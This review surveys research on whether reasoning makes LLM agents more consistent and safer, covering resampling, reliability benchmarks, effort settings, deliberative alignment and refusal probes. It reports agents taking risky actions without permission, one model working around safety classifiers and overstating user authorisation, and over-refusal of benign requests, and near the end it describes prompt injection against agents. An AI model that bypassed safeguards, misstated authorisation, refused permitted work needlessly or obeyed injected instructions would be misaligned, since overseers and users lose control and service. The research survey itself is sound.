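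Reasoning can raise a model's accuracy on a hard step from 30% to 90%, and voting over many samples can then bring it close to 100%. Without the reasoning, voting on the same step will probably produce a wrong answer.

### Sampling until a check passes

If a program can check answers, an agent can keep sampling until one passes instead of taking a vote. With a sound check, such as a proof checker, extra attempts can only help. Most checks are less dependable, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this limits what resampling can achieve.

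Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability *p*, and the check accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones. An attempt then passes with probability *q* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and the probability of returning a right answer within *N* attempts is

$$P_N = \frac{p}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^N\right)$$

If *p* is 20% and *f* is 5%, the chance of success is 20% with one attempt, 62% with five, and 78% with ten. More attempts can raise it to only about 83%, because about one in six accepted answers is wrong. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt would do better than the weaker model with any number of attempts.

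Stroebl and colleagues sampled programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which of those were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

More attempts can do harm if a wrong program is worse than none. Easy tasks usually pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of up to 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, so a developer would do better not to use them.

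Iyengar repeated part of this analysis and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are harder to catch because they are often nearly right. This result is consistent with the earlier analysis because a strong model also writes far fewer wrong programs. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

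Many tasks have no tests, so developers often ask other LLMs to judge the answers, but judges can share mistakes too. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third had been accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change added 4.8 points when the judges had 64 answers to choose from.

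No fixed number of samples or judges works well in every setting. Iyengar recommends first checking a small set of answers by other means, to measure how often the model is right and what the judges miss. In the tests, a planner that used such measurements came within one percentage point of the best possible division of the budget, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

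## Whether reasoning makes agents succeed more consistently

Voting and resampling make an agent's results more consistent by adding software around the model. Many people simply turn on reasoning and run the agent once per request. To test whether this makes success more consistent, researchers have run agents repeatedly on the same tasks and varied how much a single model reasons.

An agent can succeed more often yet become less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts scores 0.81 because it nearly always fails. If reasoning raises its success rate to 50%, its score falls to 0, although it has become much more useful. Its chance of succeeding five times out of five (pass^5) rises from practically zero to about 3%.

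### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into four dimensions and measure them in twelve ways:

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure over repeated runs |
| | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls |
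| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when users word the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Average confidence compared with the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and result on each task |
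| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the set of airline tasks in τ-bench, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

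Each agent attempted every task five times. It also received five rewordings of each request, with typos and abbreviations like those in real messages. In another test, the software gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, lists scores for all 15 agents. Four of them show the range:

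| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | All consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Highest overall score | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Lowest outcome consistency | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The most accurate agent succeeds nearly five times as often as the least accurate one, but its outcome consistency is only slightly higher. About four-fifths of the difference between their overall scores comes from predictability. Part of the difference in predictability follows directly from accuracy, since an agent that predicts success and usually fails gets a poor Brier score.

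The outcome scores imply a rough share of tasks on which an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A task scores 0.36 when four of five runs agree and 0.04 when only three agree. An agent that scores 0.85 overall therefore had mixed results on between 16% and 23% of tasks, and one that scores 0.55 had them on between 47% and 70%. These mixed results are why pass@k and pass^k differ substantially for every model that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

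Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Scores on the tracker range from 0.77 to 0.90 for action mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for action order. When tools broke, 12 of the 15 agents lost no more than 5% of their accuracy. Rewording the request hurt many of them more, with losses between 4% and 24%.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can find more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. Another possible explanation is that the score counts a weak model as consistent if it fails the same tasks every time. Higher consistency doesn't make a small model the better choice for tasks it usually fails.

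### Reasoning models against the rest

On average, the reasoning models were more reliable than the others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models do not let users choose it, so these models ran at their providers' default settings. If those settings make sampling more random, the comparison would understate the reasoning models' consistency. But reasoning models also tend to be newer and better trained, which may favour them. With only 26 airline tasks, the comparison could also easily miss a modest improvement.

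According to Princeton University, the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

People who quote the study should use the final version, because the preprint's formula gave an outcome score of zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file the test software had left accessible or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. They have since closed these routes.

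### Room to think between actions

Running one model with and without reasoning avoids most of these problems. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks without reasoning, with extended thinking, and with a "think" tool. In extended thinking, the model reasons before it starts its response. The "think" tool only gives the model a place to write down its reasoning partway through, for example after a database lookup. Anthropic also tested the tool with a prompt that showed how to reason about airline policy.

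| Configuration | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 33.2% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| Think tool and policy prompt | 58.4% | 38.4% | 34.0% |

Anthropic's text gives slightly different single-run figures, 57.0% for the best configuration and 37.0% for the plain model, and does not explain the difference.

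Anthropic concluded that the gains from thinking lasted up to five runs, which is true of extended thinking and of the tool with the prompt. The tool alone raised the average success rate by seven percentage points but did not change pass^5, the likelihood that the agent gets all five runs right.

The policy prompt made by far the largest difference, but it is unclear how much of that came from reasoning, because Anthropic did not report a run with a similar prompt and no think tool. The prompt told the model to list the rules that apply to each request, which might help even a model that writes very little. The test also included faulty airline tasks that were later removed, so the benchmark may have marked some correct behaviour as failure.

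On τ-bench's retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the think tool raised single-run success only from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic now recommends extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved.

### Turning up the effort

Most newer models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, which makes this kind of experiment easy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning in four models, using the same benchmark and surrounding software each time. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave agents episodes of five tool-use tasks, in a basic version and a harder one called drift. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks that involve conflicts between agents, with a limit of 20 steps.

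Two benchmarks from November 2026 imitate office life. *CoworkerBench* (2026) places agents in a simulated organisation, and *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests them in a shared workspace. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 built software at five effort levels.

| Study | Models | Effect of more reasoning | Direction |
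|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, extended thinking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | pass^5 from 10% to 16% | Better |
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, o4-mini | No gain in accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons | Mixed |
| *ScrambleToolBench*, basic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Complete episodes from 55% to 100% | Better |
| *ScrambleToolBench*, drift | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Complete episodes from 10% to 90% | Better |
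| *CLASHarness* | Ten models | Five improved, four unchanged, one worse | Mostly better |
| *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* | Six models | Five gained 2.7 to 5.7 points, one lost 3.7 | Mostly better |
| *CoworkerBench* | Several, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Both of these improved | Better |
| *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* | Opus 5 | Identical scores at all five levels | Uninformative |

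The 2025 result looks bad for reasoning because only 15 of the 36 comparisons showed a gain, whereas about half would by chance if effort made no difference and ties were rare. The 2026 results are more favourable, perhaps because developers have become better at training models to reason while using tools, but the different benchmarks could also explain the change.

*ScrambleToolBench* is the most relevant to consistency, because an agent completes an episode only if it succeeds at all five tasks. At low effort on the basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 3.4 tasks per episode but completed only 11 of 20 episodes. At high effort it completed all 20. Zero failures in 20 episodes is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

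Opus 5 already got full marks at the default setting, so its identical scores don't show whether more reasoning can help. It appeared to have room to improve on one task, where it scored 29 out of 31, but the researchers found that bugs in their own checker had caused both missing points.

An effort setting also affects how many turns an agent takes. In *CoworkerBench*, higher effort meant up to 57 times as many reasoning tokens per run and up to 3.8 times as many turns. An agent that takes more turns can look up more facts and check more results, which may account for part of the gain. Higher effort also raised the cost of a run with Claude Fable 5.2 from $1.05 to $7.54.

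### Tasks lost at higher effort

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examined results on individual tasks instead of averages. Agents often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some tasks that they had solved at lower effort. Higher effort therefore helps on average, but it does not guarantee a better result on a particular user's task.

Such losses can occur by chance, so they do not prove that reasoning made any task harder. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks at low effort and an 80% chance at high effort, and runs each task once at each setting, it will on average solve 24 tasks only at high effort and 14 only at low effort, even though high effort improves its chances on every task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* acknowledges that random variation could produce the losses it found. Distinguishing chance from real harm requires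 running the same task many times.

In a few cases, more reasoning does seem to make agents worse. In *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort. It got stuck repeating its reasoning and ran out of steps in 92% of its failed rounds. It might have succeeded in some of those rounds with a higher step limit, but agents in real use also have limits on time and money.

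Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that got worse in the teammate benchmark, failed in a different way. Some tasks test whether an agent will deal with a problem in the shared workspace that is nobody's job. On 28 such tasks, Kimi passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort, it wrote 26% more text but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It concentrated on its assigned task and read less of the workspace, so it was less likely to come across the problem.

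The researchers also matched runs at high and default effort on the benchmark's tasks that include a conflict. The model gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs and only at default effort in 37. More reasoning can apparently lead a model to abandon a position as well as help it defend one.

Raising the reasoning effort within a model usually helped or made no difference, but comparisons between models can give the opposite impression. Across the ten models in *CLASHarness*, those that wrote more reasoning per round had lower pass rates, with a correlation of about −0.70. The likely reason is that models write more when they find a task difficult, so the correlation is poor evidence that reasoning causes failure.

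### Whether the content of the reasoning matters

Many agents use the ReAct pattern, alternating between writing a thought and taking an action. Its inventors showed the model two solved examples with thoughts between the actions, and credited the thoughts with much of the improvement. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, tested that claim by changing the examples. They used ALFWorld, the text-based household, and 500 requests from WebShop, the simulated shop.

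In one ALFWorld example, the agent has to put a spray bottle on a toilet. The original thoughts tell it to find the bottle, then take it, then put it down. Bhambri and colleagues tried several alternatives:

- They moved all the thoughts to the start of the example, which improved performance.
- They replaced useful thoughts with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Performance was about the same.
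- They used examples of a slightly different task, such as moving one object when the real request was to move two. Performance plummeted.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly adapted a similar example and did little reasoning of their own. The placebo result resembles the finding that rows of dots can sometimes replace readable steps.

The experiment applies only to reasoning that models produced by imitating examples in a prompt. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which had the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. A current model can solve such tasks without any examples. The result is a good reason to distrust thoughts that a developer has scripted, but it is weak evidence that trained reasoning has no effect.

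### Which differences between runs matter

Two runs can differ in harmless ways. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) separated the choice of tools from the details an agent fills in, such as a search phrase or a date. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

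The sequence of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical. The arguments passed to those tools were less stable, at 0.69. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Only the stability of the tool sequence was related to success. Agents were right 90.2% of the time when the sequence was most stable and 61.2% of the time when it was less stable. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to correctness, since it rarely matters whether an agent searches for "Alice" or "alice".

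That last result depends on the tasks. An agent issuing a refund can call the right tools in the right order and still fail by passing the wrong amount as an argument. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench. An operator who monitors only the sequence of tools would miss these errors.

Yagubyan found more similarity in the order of actions than Rabanser and colleagues did, probably because most of Yagubyan's tasks needed only two or three tool calls, which can be ordered in few ways. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, reduced consistency more than the choice of model did. A company that wants more consistent results could therefore start by writing clearer instructions.

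About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. However, the study provides little evidence about reasoning. The main results exclude its one reasoning model, o1, because o1 has no temperature setting, and the results for o1 cover only seven of the 19 tasks. On those tasks, its tool sequences were about as stable as the other models', and its tool arguments were somewhat less stable.

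### Disagreement as a warning sign

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. The agents could search for articles, read them and submit an answer. Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed at least four.

| Model | Correct overall | On consistent questions | On inconsistent questions |
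|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |

Much of the gap exists because hard questions cause both disagreement and errors. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the relation between the two weakened but remained significant for three models. It disappeared for Claude, which was consistent and correct on most questions.

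An operator can use disagreement between runs as a warning even if it does not cause the errors. If agents answered only when three runs agreed and passed other questions to a person, three of the models would answer 54% to 62% of the questions and get 87% to 88% of those right. A majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. When an agent opens the wrong article early, its later steps follow from that mistake, and other runs often make the same mistake.

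The filter raised Gemini's accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. It also cannot catch an error that every run repeats. The models were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of questions. These made up 61% of Claude's errors, compared with 25% of Llama's, so disagreement between runs was least useful for detecting errors in Claude, the most consistent of the four models.

Mehta also calculated that a benchmark that runs each model once would rank two of these models in the wrong order 29% of the time. Small differences between effort settings are similarly doubtful when researchers run each task only once.

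An agent's own confidence ratings identify failures less well than disagreement between its runs does. Mehta measured how often each signal ranks a failure as riskier than a success, where guessing scores 50%. Disagreement between runs scored 65% to 74% across the three models compared, while the models' confidence ratings scored 48% to 55%. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that most models' ratings did not help identify which tasks had failed.

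More reasoning may not make agents less overconfident. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) had coding agents build statistical models and estimate how good their own results were. In one set of runs, Anthropic's Claude Code was overconfident 83% of the time and OpenAI's Codex about half the time. There was no sign that raising the reasoning effort helped, but the comparison is loose because the agents tested their work in different ways.

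### The claim that more reasoning brings more contradiction

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) report in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* that "more reasoning is associated with more inconsistency". They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. An agent had 20 chances to take a small reward, which ended the episode, or keep waiting for a larger one. Eight model families completed 84,540 episodes, and the agent took the small reward in 14,025 of them.

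The claim concerns only the text each of those agents wrote just before it gave up waiting. The researchers sorted 13,780 of these texts by how many words such as "because", "if" and "however" they contained per 100 words. They counted a text as contradictory if it included both a phrase in favour of waiting and one in favour of taking the reward.

About 15 texts (0.43%) were contradictory in the quarter with the fewest reasoning words, compared with about 65 (1.89%) in the quarter with the most. The rank correlation was 0.040, so reasoning words account for less than 0.2% of the variation in contradiction. A correlation this small can be statistically significant because the sample is large.

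The measure also tends to produce the result. An agent that weighs both options will often write that it would be better to wait, "but" that it will take the reward now. The software counts "but" as a sign of reasoning and the two statements as a contradiction, although the agent has only considered both options and chosen one.

Every text in the analysis came from an agent that had already given up, so the correlation cannot show whether reasoning makes giving up more likely. Most of the models were also small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Bogdanov and colleagues themselves describe the measure as correlational. They also warn operators not to treat long or elaborate reasoning as proof that an agent is reliable, and this warning is better supported.

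### Easy questions and misread images

Reasoning seems to help least when the model has misread an image. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave agents 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools to inspect the images and run code. Each agent tried every question three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts.

Models that solved similar numbers of questions at least once differed mainly in how often they solved them again. Inspecting images more did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that models often gave wrong answers even after inspecting an image extensively.

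Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions are grouped into families of four close variants. A model counts as consistent only if it succeeds repeatedly and on every variant.

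The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. In every family, they succeeded at least once in four attempts. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success, the average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

Ordinary, independent errors could produce a drop of this size. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a random selection of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

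Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text and symbols, plausibly because the reasoning starts from what the model has already taken from the image. If it has misread a yellow letter as green, a longer argument about the letter's position will not correct the colour.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests models on single questions, not as agents. Kelly and colleagues left out tools and multi-step tasks so that the results would reflect the model alone. An agent can sometimes zoom in, or read a web page's code instead of a screenshot. But it may have to read dozens of screenshots in one task, which gives it more chances to misread one.

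## Whether reasoning improves decisions about harm

An agent that succeeds consistently can still do harm if it accepts a harmful task or takes a harmful action during a legitimate one. A model may also refuse needlessly, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, it may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question sounds dangerous. A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so a low rate of harmful compliance means little unless the rate of over-refusal is low too.

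### Deliberative alignment

A model that can reason about its rules before acting ought to apply them better than one that has to answer at once. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method based on this idea that the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. OpenAI thought that earlier models made mistakes partly because they had to respond instantly, and partly because they had to infer the rules from many labelled examples without seeing the rules themselves.

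The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without using any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy text, and the model writes reasoning and answers that refer to the policy. A scoring model that can see the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. The model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without having it in front of it.
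4. In reinforcement learning, the same scoring model rewards answers that follow the policy.

Nobody has to write the reasoning or label the answers by hand. In an example OpenAI published, a user disguised a request for advice on taking payments the police could not trace. o1 worked out in its reasoning what the request meant, compared it with the policy, and then refused.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better at avoiding harmful outputs than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also more permissive with harmless prompts. This was the method's aim, but o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety reasoning, so the comparison cannot show how much the reasoning contributed. The models are also long out of date. OpenAI has since built on the method. According to *GPT-5 safe completions*, the training used for GPT-5 made it safer on requests that could serve good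 or bad purposes, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and considerably more helpful.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the results were better than expected but warned in *On Deliberative Alignment* against relying on the method for things it cannot do. It helps a model that already aims to follow the rules apply them with fewer mistakes. It does not correct a bad rule, and a model with other aims could use the same reasoning to pursue them. The model's earlier behaviour may also persist through the training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base models they were trained from.

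### Results with and without extended thinking

Some of Anthropic's system cards report refusals both in the standard mode and with extended thinking. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that break Anthropic's rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The slight improvement appeared in both modes, so it did not depend on extended thinking.

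Claude Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. It also refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Extended thinking raised the refusal rate, so it seems to have made the model more cautious about harmless requests, though the model still refused very few of them.

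Anthropic's summaries of its 2026 results mostly compare one model with another:

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Overall misaligned behaviour about as rare as in Opus 4.5 | Fewer excessive refusals than other recent Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 5, cybersecurity tests in Claude Code | Refused much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 | More over-refusal than Sonnet 4.6 |
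| Claude Opus 5 | High harmless response rate | Among the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Undesirable responses somewhat more often than recent Claude models | Rarely over-refused |

All four can reason at length, so their differences must come largely from other aspects of their training. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show that a reasoning model can do well on both measures, but those for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 show that a newer model may still improve on one and get worse on the other.

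Refusal rates also do not measure the problems an agent can cause while carrying out a request it was right to accept. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 notes that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broke permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

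### Predicting a refusal from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested how much thinking contributes to a model's decision whether to refuse. They used four open-weight reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The main tests used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. Four separate classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

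The researchers first asked whether they could predict the outcome before the model had written any reasoning. As a transformer processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Ri and colleagues took the final layer's hidden state at the first thinking token and reduced it to 100 numbers, *h*. They then trained a probe, a small separate model that estimates the probability of a refusal as

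$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted to examples with known outcomes. They tested the probe on examples that it had not been trained on.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that the model later refused higher than one it later answered. Guessing would give 0.5. When the probe's scores were converted into predictions of refusal or compliance, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was 76% to 88%. A similar predictor given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, so the information was in the hidden state, not the word. This information appeared mostly near the end of the model's processing of the prompt.

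### Whether later thinking changes the outcome

Ri and colleagues then sampled eight reasoning texts per prompt and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each of these beginnings they sampled eight final responses. If a share *q* of the eight were refusals, they scored the variation as

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 when the model had only the first fifth of its reasoning. A split of seven to one scores 0.44, so more than half of these beginnings must have led to eight identical outcomes.

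This score compares responses that share the same beginning. Switching thinking off is a more direct test of its effect. The researchers used 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and recorded the majority outcome in each mode. The outcome was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

Where thinking changed the outcome, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more, which reduced over-refusal but increased harmful compliance. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite. Forcing the models to think past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

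The reasoning often looks more deliberate than these results suggest it is. The researchers had three frontier models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts changed direction at least once. For each change, the researchers sampled 100 responses from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the final decision. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the sampled responses already had the same outcome.

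The changes that did have a significant effect moved the decision in the direction the text implied in 87% to 98% of cases. So these models' reasoning about safety can affect what they do, but it seldom does. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning text is an unreliable record of how a model reaches its answer.

### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden state contains information about what the model will probably do, but not that the model uses this information or that the decision is final. The on-and-off experiment is better evidence about the role of thinking because the researchers changed the thinking and measured what happened.

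An early decision may also be correct. An experienced content moderator can recognise many forbidden posts at a glance, and rereading them would change few decisions. Ri and colleagues do not treat early predictability as a fault in itself. They cite two 2026 studies in which researchers could often read a model's answer from its early hidden states on easy reasoning problems, but much less often on hard ones.

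However, early correct decisions cannot explain all of the results. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, so most of its decisions about them were wrong, and thinking did not fix them.

This result may not hold for the best current models, which are far larger than the four tested and were trained differently. The study also covers only refusal and compliance on single prompts, not conversations or an agent's actions. It is good evidence that thinking does not automatically improve decisions about harm, but it does not rule out that thinking could improve them with better training.

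### Fewer harmful answers at the cost of more refusals

Developers have tried to make reasoning models deliberate more about safety by adding reminders during reasoning or by training them further. Ri and colleagues tested nine such methods and found that reducing one kind of error, either answering harmful prompts or refusing benign ones, generally increased the other. The table shows some of the larger changes. The last column is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones, so a higher number means the model distinguished between them better.

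| Model and method | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 points |
| With ThinkSafe training | 30.9% | 44.6% | 24.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, unchanged | 70.6% | 21.2% | 8.2 points |
| With RAPO training | 17.7% | 49.9% | 32.4 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, unchanged | 47.3% | 38.5% | 14.2 points |
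| With a SafePath reminder | 31.9% | 71.9% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, unchanged | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 points |
| With STAR-1 training | 71.7% | 14.8% | 13.5 points |

SafePath starts the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to think about safety first. With this reminder, Phi-4 was more cautious but no better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, and it refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones.

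The results for Qwen3 and Olmo are less negative than the overall conclusion. Both models refused far more benign prompts after training, but the difference between their refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts also grew. Part of that growth is expected, since a model that refuses almost nothing cannot show a large difference. Olmo's difference grew enough to suggest that it also became better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

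The benign prompts came from collections designed to provoke needless refusals. Most real requests are neither harmful nor suspicious, so this table doesn't show how many users a model would annoy in practice.

### Deciding before reasoning

Other experiments on open models have found that reasoning can make decisions about harm worse. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models and then varied how much the DeepSeek-R1 family reasoned. These models were safest when they were given an empty reasoning section and had to answer immediately. Forcing them to reason for much longer than usual also made them safer than their default setting, so safety did not simply fall as reasoning increased.

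In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that three small DeepSeek-R1 models were much less safe with chain-of-thought switched on. These models learned to reason by imitating texts written by the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. A plausible explanation is that this taught them how to work towards an answer but not when to withhold one.

Their remedy was to train models to decide whether a request is harmful before they start reasoning. On StrongREJECT, a set of prompts that break common safety policies, six models complied with 26% to 67% of requests before the training and 3% to 7% after it. In deliberative alignment, the model instead reasons before it decides. Both methods seem to help, and both train the model directly on decisions about harm, which may matter more than whether it decides before or after reasoning.

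### Malicious instructions to agents

An agent must also decide which instructions to trust, since the text it reads may come from someone other than its user. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 simulated tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Each task included a malicious instruction from one of five sources, and an agent failed if it broke the safety rule the task tested. An LLM judged the runs, and two people checked every judgement, correcting fewer than 5%. The agents failed on 25% to 60% of tasks on average. These rates come from deliberate attacks, so they are not comparable with rates of rule violations in ordinary customer-service tests.

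Four of the agents could run with thinking on or off: Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate changed when thinking was on.

| Source of the malicious instruction | Effect of thinking on failures |
|---|---|
| The agent's own code or system instructions | More failures for all four agents in all three settings, by up to 42 points |
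| Results returned by internal tools | More failures in most comparisons |
| Outside content, such as product descriptions | Mixed: up to 6 points fewer for DeepSeek, 8 to 18 more for Qwen-Plus in two settings |
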